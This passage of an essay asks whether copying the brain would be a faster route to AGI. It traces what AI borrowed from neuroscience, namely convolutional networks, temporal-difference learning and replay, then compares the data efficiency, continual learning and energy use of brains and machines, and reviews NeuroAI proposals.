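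Critics can also ask which feature of life is supposed to matter. If it is self-regulation, a robot that monitors its own energy and repairs itself might qualify. If it is metabolism in living cells, Seth needs to explain why that chemistry produces experience when other processes that do the same job would not. He presents his view as a plausible alternative to functionalism and doesn't claim to have proved it.

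Fleming objects that overlooked biology might matter for planning as much as for experience. This is easier to answer in practice than in principle, because engineers can test a machine without that biology on planning tasks, though there is no agreed test for whether it feels anything.

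## Has copying the brain been the faster way to build capable AI?

The last premise of the shortcut is that copying the brain would bring AGI sooner than other routes. No route has produced AGI yet, but about eighty years of AI research provide evidence. Engineers took several important ideas from the study of brains and animals, nearly all in very simplified form. They made much of the later progress by other means, and machines now do a lot of expert work even though nobody has worked out how the brain does it. Brains still seem to learn from less data than machines, keep learning throughout life and use far less energy, so copying them might still help in those areas.

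### A loan from the cat's visual cortex

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed that networks of such devices could do simple calculations. This was badly wrong as biology, and the historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that it was "complete rubbish", but engineers found it useful. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that John von Neumann's 1945 paper on the design of digital computers cited only one other work, McCulloch and Pitts's paper. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt unveiled the perceptron, a network that learned by adjusting the weights of its connections when its predictions were wrong.

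The best-known idea that AI has borrowed from neuroscience came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who began publishing recordings from the visual cortex of cats in 1959. Some neurons, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle and place. Complex cells responded to the same angle over a wider area, as if each were pooling the signals of many simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that alternated layers modeled on the two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and his colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and its descendants, called convolutional networks, became the dominant approach in computer vision after 2012.

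A convolutional network slides a small filter across an image and applies the same weights at every position. If the filter covers 5 by 5 pixels and the image is 100 by 100, the filter has 25 weights and fits into 9,216 positions. A network that learned separate weights for each position would need 230,400 of them, and would have to learn to detect edges separately at each position.

Samuel Gershman, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, argued in 2024 that this sharing of weights contradicts what Hubel and Wiesel found. The cells they recorded were not shifted copies of one another. The cells responded to patches of the visual field that ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across and differed in shape, and some cells responded to only one eye. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also reported that the patches get bigger farther from the centre of gaze. Fukushima ignored these differences. The general plan came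 from studies of the cat, but weight sharing, which turned out to be very useful in practice, was an engineer's simplification.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, has a more tangled history. Two of its founders, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, wanted to explain how animals learn as well as to build machines that could. Animals can learn from a signal that never comes directly before a reward. If a dog learns that a bell means food, and then that a light means the bell, it starts responding to the light. Hassabis and colleagues consider this effect particularly relevant to the origins of temporal-difference learning, the method Sutton set out in 1988. Its central quantity is a prediction error:

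$$\delta = r + V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward that has just arrived, $V_{\text{now}}$ is how much reward the system was expecting, and $V_{\text{next}}$ is how much it expects from this point on. (The full version counts later rewards for slightly less.) The system raises its earlier prediction if $\delta$ is positive and lowers it if $\delta$ is negative. If a light always comes before one drop of juice, the errors are:

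| Moment | Before learning | After learning | After learning, but no juice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light comes on | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| The juice is due | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light predicted juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and they went quiet if the juice failed to come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained this puzzling signal as a temporal-difference error, a quantity from a learning algorithm that engineers already had.

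Gershman uses this history to argue that the influence in the other direction is small. Sutton and Barto published models of animal learning in 1981 and 1990, based largely on the same experiments, but only the later one used temporal-difference learning. He reasons that if the experiments had been enough to suggest the method, Sutton and Barto would have found it in 1981. They found it only after working out the structure of the engineering problem. This is a good argument that the animal data were not enough, but the data may still have helped them see which problem was worth solving.

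Replay has a similarly mixed origin. In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the pixels on the screen. It stored past moments of play and trained on random samples of them, because consecutive moments are nearly identical and training on them in order makes the network unstable. Hassabis and colleagues say this was directly inspired by a theory that the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them during rest, so that the neocortex can learn from them slowly without overwriting what it knows. But Long-Ji Lin had already trained simulated agents with experience replay by 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their recordings of sleeping rats reactivating the day's patterns. The biology may have encouraged DeepMind to use replay, but the idea was also available from earlier AI research.

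### How large is the debt?

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) called neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI and asked for a large investment in research that joins the two. The 27 signatories included LeCun, DiCarlo, Hawkins, Marblestone and Tsao. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) goes further and traces all the major leaps in AI, including attention, to neuroscience. Attention is the central mechanism of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

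Attention is the weakest example on the list of brain-inspired techniques. In a transformer, attention calculates how strongly each word in a text relates to every other word. According to The Transmitter, most neuroscientists mean something else by attention, and the transformer's version involves multiplying two patterns of activity together, which would be awkward for neurons to do. The original transformer also dropped recurrent loops, which are found throughout the brain. A decade ago, researchers expected recurrent networks, which are more like the brain, to drive progress in language processing, but the transformer overtook them.

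Backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in a deep network contributed to an error, did not come directly from neuroscience either. But Hassabis and colleagues note that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what it meant for understanding intelligence. So people who studied minds contributed to AI even when they weren't applying a particular finding about the brain.

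The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because nearly everyone agrees that AI's borrowing from the brain was coarse. Shimon Ullman, a computer scientist who studies vision, described deep networks as a "highly reductionist" model of the cortex. Gershman argues that researchers can't discover the brain's principles from recordings unless they know what kind of structure to look for, and that neuroscientists often got that knowledge from elsewhere, such as information theory or statistics. He suggests using the brain as a check instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track. Hassabis and colleagues also recommend this, along with taking inspiration directly from the brain.

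In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton said that building in knowledge helps at first but progress then stalls, while computing keeps getting cheaper.

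Convolution is a partial exception, since it is built-in structure and Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems kept it. But in 2020, researchers at Google found that transformers without convolution could match the best convolutional networks when trained on enough images.

Sutton's lesson is an argument against copying what brains know, but not necessarily against copying how they learn. He wants AI agents "that can discover like we can", and thinks programmers should build in only the methods of discovery. A general learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes hopes to find in the cortex would be one such method. The lesson challenges that hope only on speed, because while researchers look for the algorithm, others can improve existing methods by adding computation.

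The convolutional network also shows that copying the brain can be slow even when it works. Three decades passed between Hubel and Wiesel's first recordings and LeCun's digit reader, and two more before such networks dominated. Zador and Escola's group blame the delay partly on a shortage of people trained in both fields. Computers were also too slow and collections of images too small. We can't tell how much longer it would have taken without Hubel and Wiesel's work.

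### What AI could do by late 2026

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them and the permanent adds them all. A computer can find the determinant quickly. The AI systems proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson wrote that the year's earlier AI result that had most excited him was a proof that this number grows slightly faster than the square of the table's width.

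Progress on ordinary work has also been fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The model still falls short on most projects, so it isn't yet AGI as defined here, but the score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months.

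Companies publish only part of how they build such systems. *Behold Mythos!* describes an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, as a model that accepts text and images, decides how long to reason, uses software tools and can hand parts of a task to several subagents at once. Anthropic has not disclosed its size, architecture or training computation, according to *Claude Fable 5 Explained*, Brandrums' guide for businesses. Published research reveals more about the general method. Developers train a large network to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Weighted connections and learning from reward both have roots in the study of brains and animals, but outsiders can't say whether the companies have borrowed anything more recent from that research.

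AI reached advanced mathematics while its physical skill lagged behind, an order that has surprised some supporters of the brain route. In 2022 Zador and Escola's group argued that most of the work of building general AI lay in matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam as a real one does. AI's physical skill is now improving too. On RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, Anthropic reports 64.9 percent for Fable 5.2, compared with 39.4 percent for the next-best model in its table.

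### How much data does a child get?

A 12-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words. The largest published training datasets for language models contain 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which is 150,000 to 400,000 times as many. If a learning algorithm in the brain accounts for that difference, it would be well worth copying.

In June 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that most of the difference comes from unfair comparisons. The post, *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, begins with what else a child takes in. LeCun had estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have already sent the brain 57 times as much data as a language model reads. The writer corrected several of his figures, including how much each fibre of the optic nerve carries, and extended the estimate to age 12:

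$$\text{Vision: } 10^6\times10\times1.2\times(2\times10^8)=2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

$$\text{Text: } (4\times10^{13})\times4=1.6\times10^{14}\ \text{bits}$$

The first line multiplies the number of fibres in one optic nerve by the bits each carries per second and by the child's waking seconds. It also includes a small factor for the second eye, which sees mostly the same scene. The second line multiplies the number of tokens a model is trained on by the information in each. By this count, the child gets about 15 times as much data as the model, rather than hundreds of thousands of times less.

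Byrnes replied that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. He thinks vision supplies more than 99 percent of sensory data, though he had not checked that figure and the writer puts the share nearer half. If Byrnes is right, a blind child takes in less information than a large language model gets from its training text. He also pointed out that a fair count would include the images that models train on. His objection makes it unlikely that the volume of visual data explains how children learn so much from so few words.

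The writer's argument about prior knowledge is stronger. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters by disguising the ladders, monsters and keys in a simple video game so that players couldn't guess what anything was for. The time people needed to finish the game rose from under two minutes to more than twenty. Hiding what objects were or did hardly affected an artificial agent playing a similar game, because it had never relied on that knowledge.

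Newer algorithms also learn from much less experience. Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned to predict what happens next in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised inside its own predictions and learned to find diamonds without playing the real game, beating earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 plays Atari games better than people on average after the equivalent of two hours' practice, but it beat the human score in only 15 of 26 games. In Private Eye, it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000. *Bigger, Better, Faster*, by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, had earlier described a system that passed the human average on this benchmark, partly by using bigger networks.

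Size may matter because larger networks generally need less data. A widely used formula predicts a language model's error $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A larger $N$ shrinks the middle term, so a bigger network can reach the same error with fewer tokens. The brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in one of the largest models. But the last term doesn't depend on $N$, so no increase in size can make up for a severe shortage of data. By this formula, size explains only part of how a child learns from 100 million words.

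Byrnes still thinks that brains learn in ways no existing algorithm can. His test is a machine that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then learns to drive in 30 hours. He argues that if a known algorithm could do this, companies would have used it, because it would be far easier than what they have done. The writer answered that such a machine might not fit in a car, because a car's computer can only hold a network thousands of times smaller than a brain. Nobody has run the experiment, but the writer gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving and a few familiar improvements, could drive as well as a person.

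The disagreement affects how much AI could gain from copying the brain. Byrnes expects a better algorithm to need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. The writer thinks most ways of learning from less data need more computation, since the machine has to imagine, replay and plan more for each real experience. If so, a brain-like learner would be valuable where data are scarce, but AGI would still need a lot of computation.

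### Learning on the job, and on 20 watts

The clearest advantage of brains is that they keep learning. A doctor improves with every patient, whereas most AI systems stop learning when training ends. A language model can pick up an unfamiliar programming tool by reading its manual once, and Fable 5 can take in up to a million tokens at a time. But a model doesn't retain this material afterward, because reading it doesn't change the connections in its network. Developers can retrain a model on new material, but that can damage what it learned before.

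In 2017, DeepMind researchers published elastic weight consolidation, a brain-inspired method to keep neural networks from forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones. It identifies the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks and makes them harder to change. Hassabis and colleagues link it to experiments in which some enlarged synapses in mice stayed enlarged for months, and the mice forgot a task when researchers reversed the enlargement. The method helped a network learn several Atari games in turn, but continual learning remains unsolved for large models.

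Energy is harder to compare. Training a frontier language model takes about 50 gigawatt-hours, according to Zador and Fellous's group. A brain running on 20 watts for 20 years uses

$$20\ \text{W}\times 20\ \text{years}\approx 3.5\ \text{megawatt-hours}$$

so the model's training uses about 14,000 times as much. But developers train a model once and then run many copies of it. Spread over a million users, 50 gigawatt-hours is 50 kilowatt-hours each, as much as a brain uses in about three and a half months, though running the model takes more energy on top. The calculation also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that prepared the brain to learn.

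Brains save energy partly because their neurons seldom fire, and firing uses far more energy than resting. Synapses also store and process information in the same place, whereas ordinary computers spend much of their energy moving data between memory and processor. Engineers have built chips on these principles. When Harvard opened an institute for the study of natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested limiting its computing to the wattage of a light bulb to force researchers to learn from the brain, but the institute didn't take his advice.

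As Byrnes argued, a machine needn't be as efficient as a brain to be worth running. The energy gap is therefore a better argument for studying brains to improve efficiency than for copying them as the fastest way to AGI.

### Proposals to import more of the brain

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving language models actions, episodic memory, and a structure that builds large concepts and plans from smaller ones. Like Seth, the paper starts from the theory that the brain is constantly predicting, much as a language model is trained to predict the next token. But a brain also predicts the results of its own movements. Language models learn what "soft" means from other words, not from pressing an avocado as a person can. Rao and colleagues would therefore separate the part of the system that predicts the world from the part that chooses actions,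 and feed each chosen action to the predictor before it is carried out.

In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, because the only agreed examples of it have one. This is weak evidence, since those examples are also all made of living cells, and the same reasoning would imply that no machine could have general intelligence.

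| Proposed feature | How far it has got |
|---|---|
| Predicting the effects of actions | It works in Minecraft, and Waymo trains its driving software on billions of simulated miles. |
| Episodic memory | Language models can look up stored documents, but doing so doesn't change their connections. |
| Concepts and plans built from parts | Small models have used it for vision, recognising the parts of objects and finding routes. |
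| Neuromodulators and more varied neurons | Early experiments found that small networks learned better when their neurons fired at different rates. |
| Chips that compute only when a signal arrives | They save energy on suitable tasks, but frontier models still run on ordinary processors. |

Only the first has strong evidence at large scale, and that evidence comes from games and driving rather than general reasoning. The idea also owes little to recent brain research. In 1991, Sutton built a program that learned from imagined experience, and the theory of mental models that inspired it dates from 1943.

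Supporters of these proposals no longer promise that copying the brain will be faster. Zador and Fellous's group say their research complements industry's work and will supply new designs whether current methods reach their limits "in three years or in fifteen". They hope for a rough simulation of a mouse brain within five years and a working simulation of a human brain within twenty, but AGI could arrive by another route long before then.

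### Could AI explain the brain first?

AI may end up helping neuroscience more than the reverse. The psychologist Katharina Dobs told The Transmitter that networks engineers had trained to recognise images were the first models able to predict how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to pictures. Researchers match a network's activity to the monkey's for some of the pictures, then test the match on others. The training did not require the networks to resemble a brain. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) discuss the hope that such networks could serve as theories of perception, thought and action, since they learn their computations from experience and scientists don't have to specify them.

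A model can predict brain activity well without explaining it, though. Gershman notes that even recent models of the visual cortex predict its activity only slightly better than an untrained network does, and leave much of the activity unexplained. Artificial networks are also poorly understood. OpenAI's engineers know every connection and weight in ChatGPT but don't deeply understand how it works. Naselaris told Quanta Magazine that comparing networks with brains is like "the myopic leading the myopic". Still, researchers can stop a network, alter one part and run it again as often as they like, which they can't do with a brain. They have already used this method to find something like a workspace inside a language model.

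Advanced AI could also help by doing neuroscience itself. AI already traces most of the neurons in wiring maps, and systems that can prove hard theorems might find patterns in brain data that people have missed. They would still depend on experiments, many of which take years, so progress could be much slower than in mathematics. But if AI explains how the brain produces intelligence, the explanation will come too late to be a shortcut, because the AI that found it would already have many of the abilities it was supposed to provide.
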